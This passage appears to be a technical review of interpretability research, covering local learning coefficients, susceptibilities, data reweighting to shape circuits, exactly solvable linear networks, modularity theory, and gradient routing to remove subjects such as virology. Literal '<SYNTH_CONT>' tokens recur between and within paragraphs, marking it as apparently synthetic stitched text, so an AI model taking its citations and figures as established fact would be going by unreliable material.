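The coefficient is 1 for the second network and ½ for the first. A direction adds ½ if the loss rises with the square of the distance from the solution, which is the usual case, ¼ if it rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss doesn't change. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that it leaves many directions free.

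### The trade-off between fit and complexity

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives every weight setting a probability according to how well it predicts $n$ training examples. The probability of a whole region depends on its free energy, which for large $n$ is approximately

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda(w^*)\log n,$$

where $L_n(w^*)$ is the average loss at the best point in the region. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

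Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 1.00 nats and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.99 and a coefficient of 50. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution gains 10 from its better fit but loses 276 for its complexity, so the simple one is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, the complex solution gains 1,000 and loses 461, so it is more probable. The probability shifts quite abruptly from the simple solution to the complex one at about 43,000 examples. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient is always more probable.

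In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this picture as a guide to ordinary training, where new abilities also tend to appear in stages.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. The usual estimator, from Lau and colleagues, starts at the trained weights and wanders around them. At each step the sampler moves the weights slightly down the loss gradient, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. (This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.) In the long run it should visit each weight setting $w$ with a probability proportional to

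$$\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it stays near the trained weights. The estimate is the average rise in loss over the visited settings, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

If $n\beta$ is 30 and the loss is on average 0.4 nats higher than at the start, the estimate is 12. Multiplying by $n\beta$ makes the estimate match the definition, because an ordinary direction raises the average loss by about $1/(2n\beta)$ and so contributes ½.

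### Stages in the training of a small model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. They treated each plateau in the smoothed curve as the boundary between two stages, then looked for changes in the model that coincided with those stages.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
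|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model made better use of earlier text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The stages were similar in runs from other seeds. The researchers drew the boundaries from the coefficient alone, so they could not place them to suit an interpretation. But anyone who tries enough measures will probably find something that changes during a long stretch of training, so the match between stages and abilities is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Hoogland and colleagues call for work to establish whether the link is causal.

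The coefficient fell during LM3, so by this measure the model became simpler as it learned. It also fell in a second network, trained to continue sequences of numbers generated by a linear rule. Many weights in that network's final normalisation layer went to zero and stopped affecting the output. The network got worse at handling unusually large inputs even as it improved on typical ones. The example of the two solutions explains only increases in the coefficient. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem.

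### One head, one kind of data

A local learning coefficient for the whole model can show that something has changed but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore restricted the coefficient in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They measured it for one attention head by letting the sampler move only that head's weights, and for one kind of data, such as program code, by computing the loss on that data alone.

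In the same 3-million-parameter model, the heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types they had assigned based on the heads' behaviour, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple rule. The final coefficients alone were not enough to group the heads confidently.

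The model's two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. The researchers ablated each head and read the passages where the loss rose most. As predicted, the passages for the head with the higher coefficient on code contained more punctuation and special characters.

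They also found a first-layer head whose function changed during training. At step 8,500, it predicted simple token sequences by itself. By the end of training, ablating it impaired bracket matching, which a second-layer head specialised in. Patching experiments suggested that the second-layer head relied on the first-layer heads for nested brackets but hardly at all for unnested ones.

These results concern separate parts, and the coefficient would be less useful for finding separate copies. Two heads that do the same work can compensate for each other, as they can under ablation, so both could have low coefficients.

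### Measuring each part's response to the data

Susceptibilities connect parts of the model to individual pieces of text more directly. Suppose we make one continuation slightly more common in the training data, say "Island" after "Pharos". The susceptibility of a head is the resulting change in how much loss the head's freedom to vary causes on average. A standard result from statistical physics makes retraining unnecessary, because the response to a small push equals a covariance in the system without the push. For a component $C$, a context $x$ and a next token $y$,

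$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right].$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, $L$ is the average loss over all text, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss when only the weights of $C$ move. The covariance is over weight settings near the trained ones, drawn with the same kind of sampler.

As a simplified example, suppose the sampler visits two settings of one head. In the first, the average loss rises by 0.1 and the loss on "Island" by 0.2. In the second, they rise by 0.3 and 1.0. The loss on "Island" therefore rises by 0.1 more than the average in the first setting and by 0.7 more in the second, where the head is damaged more. The covariance between this excess and the rise in average loss is 0.03, and the susceptibility is its negative, −0.03. A negative susceptibility suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive one that it hinders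 the prediction.

The next step is to arrange the values in a matrix with one row for each head and one column for each token in its context. With two heads and three tokens, it might be

$$\chi=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&4\\3&5&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Singular value decomposition finds the main directions of such a matrix, each of which pairs a combination of heads with a combination of tokens. In this example, the squared entries sum to 100. The first direction weights both heads equally and all three tokens equally, and it accounts for 96 of that total. The second direction contrasts the first head with the second and the first token with the second. It accounts for only the remaining 4, but it contains all the differences between the heads.

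### Pictures of a model's development

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) computed these vectors for Hoogland and colleagues' language model and for three more with different seeds. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The researchers plotted the 16-dimensional vectors using UMAP, a dimension-reduction method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and coloured the points by type of token. Biologists also use UMAP to follow cells as an embryo develops.

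The result is a long, thin shape, because one direction dominates. This direction separates tokens that most heads promote from tokens that most heads oppose, and it accounted for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. The second direction reflects the induction circuit. An earlier study by Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately and found that this direction picked out the previous-token heads, the induction heads and a head that attends to the current token, in all four seeds. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second direction's share of the variance among repeated word pairs rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Over the same period, the shape visibly thickened and repeated pairs separated from other tokens. The heads in the induction circuit differ from seed to seed, but the overall arrangement was much the same.

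The picture also contained an unexpected fin sticking out from the main body. It was formed by spaces that follow other spaces, with longer runs of spaces further out. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned to count spaces, possibly using many heads at once, but they can't yet explain how. Their tokenizer may have contributed to the fin, because it has only 5,000 tokens and leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

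### Changing the data to change the structure

If susceptibilities describe how structure responds to data, it should be possible to calculate which data would produce a desired structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, where $dh$ is the change in the weight given to each token in training and $d\mu$ is the response of each component. Inverting this gives

$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

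where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that would produce the desired response. In the matrix above, strengthening the first head's response relative to the second's would mean giving more weight to the first token, less to the second and the same to the third.

For the induction circuit, this means reweighting the text along the second direction. Wang and Murfet measured every token in the text from about 4,000 training steps and multiplied the loss on the most strongly induction-like tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four new models for each setting. Hardly any induction heads formed with a factor of 0, while with 2 or 4 they formed earlier than usual. The unweighted models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a factor of 4 often had three.

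The theory predicts this result, but the experiment isn't a demanding test of it. Induction heads handle repeated text, so anyone would expect them not to form in a model that learns nothing from repeated text. The experiment doesn't include a comparison with models in which simple repeats are reweighted without using susceptibilities, which would show what the susceptibility calculation adds. The intervention was also not entirely selective, since a factor of 0 changed the heads' responses to numbers, opening brackets and word endings. The sign of the raw susceptibilities doesn't fit the simple reading either, because the induction heads' values for repeated pairs are positive, which should mean that the heads oppose repetition. The heads stand out by the size of their values, and Wang and Murfet interpret the second direction as the balance between the circuit and the rest of the model.

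The second experiment is more impressive because the result was not obvious beforehand. Small transformers learn to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which method it uses, since a model that checks nesting scores near 1 on them and one that counts scores near 0.

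Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for models of both kinds and looked for training examples that would raise one solution's learning coefficient more than the other's. They identified two types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to have more closing than opening brackets partway through. Both algorithms reject both types, so the examples don't directly favour either algorithm. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new models on each of three datasets.

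| Training data | Average score on omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count. As predicted, the learning coefficient had risen for nesting models and barely changed for counting models. With more "almost equal" sequences, the models shifted towards nesting, also as predicted. Wang and Murfet had expected this to happen because the coefficient would rise for counting models, but it fell for both kinds, and further for nesting models. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes infinitesimal changes. The method therefore identified useful data in both cases, but correctly predicted how the coefficient would change in only one.

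These retraining experiments are stronger evidence than the pictures. Almost any cloud of points has bumps and stripes, and a knowledgeable viewer can find a meaning for many of them afterwards. Wang and Murfet predicted what would happen to new models and tested those predictions with two measures that don't involve susceptibilities, a standard test for induction heads and answers to new bracket sequences. Their experiments on the fins are evidence of intermediate strength, because they also tested predictions about new models but again relied on a UMAP picture. Replacing runs of spaces with single spaces in the training text smeared out the spacing fin, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets produced a new fin for brackets.

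### Shapes in a projection

UMAP can distort distances between distant points and make sparse regions look dense. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely only on large-scale features of the embryology pictures. The share of variance along the second direction doesn't depend on UMAP, so it would be evidence for the induction circuit even without the picture.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) also avoid the problem by searching for clusters in the original space. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They then looked for groups with a low ratio of outside links to total links, almost the same ratio that Filan used for groups of neurons. The search found 510 clusters, including ones for contractions, logical connectives such as "therefore", and opening brackets in mathematical functions.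 Full stops used as decimal points and full stops at the end of statements fell into different clusters, so the method doesn't simply group identical tokens.

Half of the clusters matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. This gives the clusters some independent support, although autoencoder features are themselves uncertain. A cluster shows that the heads respond similarly to several tokens, but not that a separate part of the model handles them.

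### Sampler settings

Every estimate depends on the sampler's step size and on $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and there is usually no known answer to check it against. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 for five experiments, tuned each time to keep the sampler stable. Researchers can test samplers in cases where theory gives the true coefficient. *From Global to Local* (2025) does this for networks without non-linear functions, with up to about 100 million parameters, and finds that samplers that adapt their step size perform better. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this kind for transformers. In their own estimates, Wang and Hoogland's group trust the order of two heads' coefficients more than the values.

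The most thorough test comes from outside Timaeus. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets, then compared the geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs with the effect of removing each one. With the standard settings, the sampler used to estimate the geometry moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the area around the trained model. When the pull back towards the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull.

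Ji and colleagues therefore kept the weights within a region where the predictions stay the same, and measured how steeply the loss curves upwards there. Changes in a component's total curvature between checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of removing it (median rank correlation 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. Total curvature is thus better evidence of when a model is changing than of which part is changing. More specific measures distinguished between components, although one of them, a count of constrained directions, did not track the growth of a circuit component after it had formed.

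Curvature is older and more familiar than the learning coefficient, so their result also raises the question of how much the newer measure adds. Hoogland and colleagues found that curvature did not show clear stage boundaries in their network for number sequences. Ji and colleagues found that whatever a sampler measures beyond curvature comes from leaving the region where predictions are preserved. The learning coefficient's advantage in a very small network may therefore not carry over to a large one.

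### From Bayesian theory to ordinary training

The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent follows one path through the weights. The theory also defines the coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, which a model partway through training has probably not reached. Hoogland and colleagues reply that their estimates were stable throughout training as long as the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough.

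How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. If it is used to describe a checkpoint, it only has to respond to real changes in the model, which researchers can check with ablations. If it is used to predict which of two solutions training will reach, gradient descent has to favour the same solutions as Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis with some evidence in its favour, and their bracket experiment adds more, though only for one simple task.

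### Cost and scale

Training the 3-million-parameter model once takes about 15 million forward passes (runs of the network on one sample). Computing the susceptibilities for one picture takes about 40 million, and the induction experiment took 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many as training. Wang and Murfet argue that measurement takes less compute relative to training as models grow. The compute for a well-proportioned training run grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute for measuring a fixed set of tokens grows in proportion to it. For a model ten times as large, one picture would then take about a quarter of the compute used for training, instead of nearly three times as much. This relative reduction is less certain for reweighting, which requires measurements on the training text itself, because larger models train on more text. Wang and Murfet suggest training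 a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

Most of the detailed findings come from the 3-million-parameter model and Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters from Pythia-14M remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. By late 2026, according to Ji and colleagues, others had applied learning coefficients or susceptibilities to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers. Nobody had independently established what the components of those models do, so it is hard to tell whether the measurements identify real parts at that size.

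## Predicting internal structure from the training data

Wang and Murfet needed measurements from trained models to calculate how a change in the data would reshape a model. Forecasts of which features will last need an early checkpoint. A stricter kind of prediction is made before training starts, using only the training data and the network's design. This works almost completely for one very simple kind of network, where a formula gives what the network will learn, in what order and how fast. Researchers have since extended the calculation to networks with several pathways and, with less success, to transformers.

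### A network simple enough to solve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions. It turns an input $x$ into $W_2W_1x$, which a single layer could also compute. Its training is still complicated because each layer's learning speed depends on the other layer's current weights.

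Suppose such a network has to list the properties of six animals, three birds and three fish. Each animal has its own input unit. The birds share five properties, such as feathers and a beak, and each has one property of its own, such as being yellow. The fish follow the same pattern with different properties. The correlations between inputs and outputs then form a table that shows which animal has which property. Singular value decomposition, which Wang and colleagues used on susceptibilities, splits this table into modes:

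$$\Sigma=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}.$$

Here $v_\alpha$ is a combination of inputs, $u_\alpha$ is a combination of outputs, and $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the mode. The table has two modes of strength 4, one for birds and one for fish, and four modes of strength 1, which distinguish the species within each group. The group modes are stronger because several animals and several properties contribute to each.

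Let $m$ be how much of a mode the network has learned. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the modes start out without overlapping, each mode follows its own equation,

$$\tau\frac{dm}{dt}=2m(s-m),$$

where $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because $m$ is tiny, and slow again at the end because $m$ is close to its target $s$. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$m(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/m_0}.$$

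Setting $m=s/2$ gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{m_0}-1\right).$$

With a starting strength $m_0$ of 0.001, this is $(\tau/8)\ln 3999$, or about 1.04τ, for the group modes and $(\tau/2)\ln 999$, or about 3.45τ, for the species modes. If the learning rate is 0.01, these times are 104 and 345 passes through the data. After 200 passes, the network has learned nearly all of the group modes but only 5% of each species mode. It correctly gives the canary all five bird properties, but also roughly a third of each bird's individual property, as if the canary were an average bird.

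Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a family tree with five levels. The calculated curves approximated learning reasonably well in networks that started from small random weights, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. The curves also fitted networks with tanh neurons, but the researchers warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) uses the same kind of network as a model of how people acquire concepts.

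The theory also predicts that a hidden layer with too few neurons will keep only the strongest modes. With two hidden neurons, the example network would learn about birds and fish but never learn to tell a canary from a robin. If the layer has enough neurons, competition drives the modes into perpendicular directions. The data don't determine which directions these are, because rotating the hidden layer and both sets of weights together doesn't change what the network computes. The theory therefore doesn't predict that each mode will have its own neurons.

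### Shared pathways learn faster

A plain linear network can't ignore one of its inputs in some tasks and use it in others. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, added gates, which switch parts of a linear network on or off for each task. Their network has to learn the same mapping from each of several input domains to each of several output domains. For example, a system might take questions in any of ten languages and answer in any of the ten, always from the same facts, which makes 100 tasks. Each language has its own input and output weights, and the gates switch on only the ones a task needs. Between these weights, all 100 tasks could share one hidden pathway, or each could have its own.

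Both arrangements can fit the training data perfectly, but they learn at different speeds. Let $M$ be the number of domains on each side and $P$ the number of tasks that share a hidden pathway. For a mode with strength $S$ in the input–output correlations and $D$ in the input correlations,

$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_2B_1\,(S-B_2B_1^2D),\qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\,(S-B_2B_1^2D).$$

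Here $B_1$ is how strongly the input and output weights carry the mode, $B_2$ is the same for the hidden weights, and the bracket is the remaining error. With ten languages, a pathway that serves one task has a factor of 0.01 in both equations. A pathway that serves all 100 tasks has a factor of 0.1 in the equation for $B_1$ and 1 in the equation for $B_2$. At the same weights and error, its outer layers learn 10 times as fast and its hidden layer 100 times as fast, because every task trains it. When a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error first, leaving the others little to learn.

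This bias towards sharing gets stronger as training pairs each input domain with more output domains. In simulations with ten domains, the network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the pairs, and it then also handled the pairs it had not been trained on. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen tested this on images by transforming the pictures and their labels in many ways, creating 10,000 tasks with handwritten digits and 1,600 with small photographs. Performance on untrained pairs again became nearly perfect at about 40% coverage. That is a good result for a theory of linear pathways, although the researchers still set the gates in the networks they tested.

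The outcome also depends on the starting weights. If the weights start large, the random connections are already rich enough to solve the tasks, and each domain keeps its own random representation throughout training. Networks with large and small starting weights all learned the tasks they practised, but only those with small starting weights could also solve the tasks they hadn't practised. The training data alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a network will have one shared representation or several separate ones.

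The race theory may explain why Howe and Wingate's models mostly failed to share between cloned vocabularies, even though it predicts a bias towards sharing. In the ordinary text from those experiments, each copy is only ever followed by the same copy. Each input domain is therefore paired with a single output domain, and the theory predicts that the bias is weakest in that case. This doesn't explain why translation pairs, which supply the missing combinations, helped with eight copies and not with two.

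### When a network separates two things

In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network will keep a general rule apart from knowledge of individual cases. In their example, eight objects are large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives these features and signals that identify each object. One of its outputs depends on a single feature, say a left turn for large objects, and others are unique to each object. The network could work out the turn from size alone, a method that would also succeed for an object it has never seen, or it could partly memorise the turn for each object.

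For every dataset of this type, a network with one shared hidden layer learns to use both size and identity to produce the turn. Whenever a large object appears, that object's identity signals are active too, so size and identity belong to the same mode and gradient descent strengthens both connections together. In one case that Jarvis and colleagues simulate, with three identity signals per object, their equations imply that 8/11 of the signal for the turn comes from size and 3/11 from identity. Dividing the hidden layer into modules prevents this only if the division is perfect, because a module that receives any of the identity signals will still use them.

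Jarvis and colleagues tested the prediction on pictures of three handwritten digits side by side. A network had to name each digit and also pick the whole number out of 1,000 possibilities. The theory predicts that the second task will interfere with the first when both use the same hidden layers. They compared an ordinary image network with one split into two streams, each with half as many filters. As predicted, only the split network's digit labels carried over well to new pictures. The researchers made the split themselves, so the experiment shows the benefit of having the right modules but doesn't show that training produces them.

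This standard is stricter than the one Han and colleagues used. A network can pass their test for specialised neurons and still be far from cleanly divided.

Modules can form without a built-in split if activity is penalised, according to Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. In their model, neurons can't have negative activity, and both activity and large weights use energy. They calculate which representation of several quantities uses the least energy without losing information.

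Take two uncorrelated quantities that each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A neuron that carries one of them has to add a constant of 1 to stay above zero, and the cost of a constant is its square. Two separate neurons therefore cost 1 + 1 = 2. A single neuron that carries the sum has to add enough to cover the lowest sum in the data. If both quantities can be −1 at once, it needs a constant of 2, which costs 4, so separate neurons are cheaper. If the data never contain both low values together and the lowest sum is −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of 1 and is cheaper. In general, mixing pays when

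$$b_{\text{mixed}}^2<b_1^2+b_2^2 .$$

So whether the best representation keeps the quantities separate or mixes them depends mainly on whether their extreme values occur together, and much less on whether they are correlated. In one dataset, removing a single point at a corner of the range changed the best representation from separate to mixed.

Dorrell and colleagues proved this for linear networks and then tested it on a non-linear one. The network saw images with one bright pixel and reported which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within the region. When all combinations occurred, different neurons carried the two answers. As the theory predicts, leaving out combinations of extreme values made neurons mix the two answers much more than other changes that made the answers equally dependent on each other. Removing the combinations along the diagonal, for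 example, caused no mixing. The neurons separated only when the network was penalised for energy use. Training a language model with weight decay applies a mild version of such a penalty, but nobody has shown that it is enough to separate the neurons.

The result resembles the case for superposition, where features can overlap if they rarely occur together. Here, though, even a single co-occurrence can be decisive, because no information may be lost. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, very rare combinations stopped having an effect.

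Their work also shows how researchers could overcount mixed neurons. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron tracked only one object. Someone who knew about only two of the objects would find that the third object's neurons respond to both, and would wrongly call those neurons mixed.

### How much carries over to transformers

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, apply modes to language. They make a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 if it doesn't. They then subtract each column's average, so if three words out of ten can follow a context, the entries in its column become 0.7 and −0.3. For a small set of sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is …", the strongest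 mode separates plants from animals and the next one separates mammals from other animals. They report that the model learns the strongest modes first, as in the linear network. Their argument for this order assumes squared error, which language models don't normally use. It also treats the activations for each context as freely adjustable, which leaves out how a transformer computes them from the words.

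*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) makes a more direct prediction about attention heads. It studies artificial sequences in which some earlier positions matter more than others for the answer. Its theory predicts that all heads will first attend to the most important positions, then leave this common pattern one at a time, in order of importance. Three heads did this in two set-ups with different architectures and losses. The theory also correctly predicted that when one head moves to a new position, the others partly cancel its leftover attention to the old ones, which is another way heads compensate for each other. The timing is less well tested, because the comparison with simulations restarts the theoretical curves at the beginning of each stage.

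The step-by-step order of learning can disappear if the training method changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies a simplified form of attention without the usual non-linear function. Under ordinary gradient descent, its heads grow one at a time, with the rest staying near zero. Muon is a newer optimiser that rescales each update so that weak directions grow about as fast as strong ones. A simplified version of Muon removes the order, both for heads and for the modes of a linear network. A forecast that holds for one optimiser may therefore fail for another on the same data.

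Different parts of a transformer may also separate to different degrees. *FlexUMM* (2026) describes an experiment with two artificial tasks that have a common goal and private goals, and compares the weight changes that each task requires. In the attention layers, the two tasks required similar changes at every depth. In the MLPs, the required changes became less similar with depth and conflicted in the deeper layers. The experiment made the private goals more important with depth, so some increase in conflict was expected. The difference between attention and MLPs is more informative and suggests that pressure to separate falls mainly on the MLPs. However, the experiment measured the conflict during training rather than predicting it in advance.

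### Why ordinary text is harder

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) computes modes for short runs of tokens in real text and finds that many reflect punctuation, closing brackets and other structural features. One mode groups contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected", presumably because "to" follows all of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly a model responds to each mode. They expect the response to be near zero until the model has developed structure for that pattern, but have not yet shown this.

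Longer contexts are a serious obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token contexts, and almost any passage of a few dozen tokens occurs only once. Predicting whether knowledge will be stored together or separately would require recognising when differently worded passages call for the same knowledge, and a table of exact contexts can't show this.

There is little evidence from natural text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that models learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones. This fits the theory, but it also fits the much simpler rule that practice helps, and the researchers measured the order afterwards instead of predicting it. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on speech to children, with separate tokens for the objects around them, and measured how much an object's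 token helped the model predict the spoken word for it. Early in training, this depended on how often the two tokens occurred together, but later improvements did not follow those counts. Simple statistics of the data may therefore predict the first phase of learning but not the later phase, in which more complicated structure forms.

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that training has been proved to proceed in stages for some linear networks, and for two-layer non-linear networks on specific data. It is not yet known whether this holds for the whole course of training in deeper networks.

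We also lack a list of the tasks. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen set the gates for every example, Jarvis and colleagues knew which inputs carried the general rule, and Dorrell and colleagues knew which quantities the network had to represent. Web text has no such labels, so a language model has to learn which parts to use when. The race theory suggests that the model will favour whichever division lets the most tasks share a pathway, but the theory provides no way to derive the possible divisions from the text.

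## Training a model so that its compartments are known in advance

A developer can choose how a network will divide up its knowledge and train it to do so, instead of trying to predict the division. For example, they could reserve a few neurons for virology before training starts and let virology texts change only those neurons. They would then not need to search the finished model for its virology neurons, and deleting them should remove the knowledge. Some other methods let the subjects emerge during training. Others only penalise connections or limit their number, so that whatever parts form are easier to interpret.

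| Method | What the developer fixes | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Which labelled texts may change which weights | What those weights compute, and which weights unlabelled texts change |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | The number and size of the experts | Which experts process each token |
| EMO | That all tokens of a document share a pool of experts | Which experts form a pool, and for which subjects |
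| Brain-inspired modular training | A position for each neuron and a price for long connections | Which neurons form groups, and what the groups do |
| Weight-sparse training | How many weights may differ from zero | Which weights those are, and what circuits they form |

### Routing the updates

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted this for selected texts in three steps:

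1. Label the texts, or single tokens, that concern the target subject, and choose the weights that should hold what the model learns from them.
2. Train the model. Every text runs through the whole network, but on labelled text a mask blocks the gradient outside the chosen region. Unlabelled text changes all the weights as usual.
3. After training, delete the chosen weights or set them to zero.

The mask affects only the backward pass, which calculates how the loss $L$ depends on each unit $v$ from the units $u$ that receive its output:

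$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose $v$ feeds two units, which contribute 0.3 and −0.1 to its gradient. The ordinary gradient is 0.2, but if the mask sets $\alpha$ to 0 for the second unit, the gradient is 0.3. The mask changes how the network's weights are updated, but not its output for that text.

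In the simplest demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of the 32 numbers and 5–9 to the second, and penalised activity in both halves. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It reconstructed 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every picture of 0–4. This separation is hard to achieve because networks trained on only one set of digits normally encode the other set well too.

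They next trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons for these stories, deleted them after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this removed more of the model's knowledge about forests than any other method they tried, including filtering (training a new model without the labelled stories). When they labelled all of them, the filtered model was the most resistant to relearning. The routed model also did worse on the remaining stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it did.

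In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not specific to virology. A difference appeared after the model was retrained on web text for 32 steps. Even after further retraining on two virology texts, its loss was still 0.18 nats higher than before deletion on virology, but only 0.03 higher on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the loss calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

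### Why unlabelled texts end up in the same place

Routing a few words to one part of a model can also bring related words there. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

This effect is called absorption. The labelled text first creates features in the chosen region, and those features also activate on related unlabelled text and improve the prediction there. As in the race theory, little error remains to teach other weights the same thing, so the knowledge doesn't form elsewhere. A comparison with DEMix, which gives each kind of text its own MLPs, supports this explanation. In DEMix, unlabelled forest stories never pass through the forest MLPs, so those MLPs can't absorb them, and deletion worked only when all the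 stories had labels.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption with an improved method, selective gradient masking. Cloud and colleagues' earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets labelled text change some outside weights. Shilov and colleagues compute all gradients normally, then discard those for weights outside the region. They also switch the region off while the model trains on texts clearly about something else, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Texts with uncertain labels train the whole network as usual.

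They tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, reserving one attention head in 32 and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

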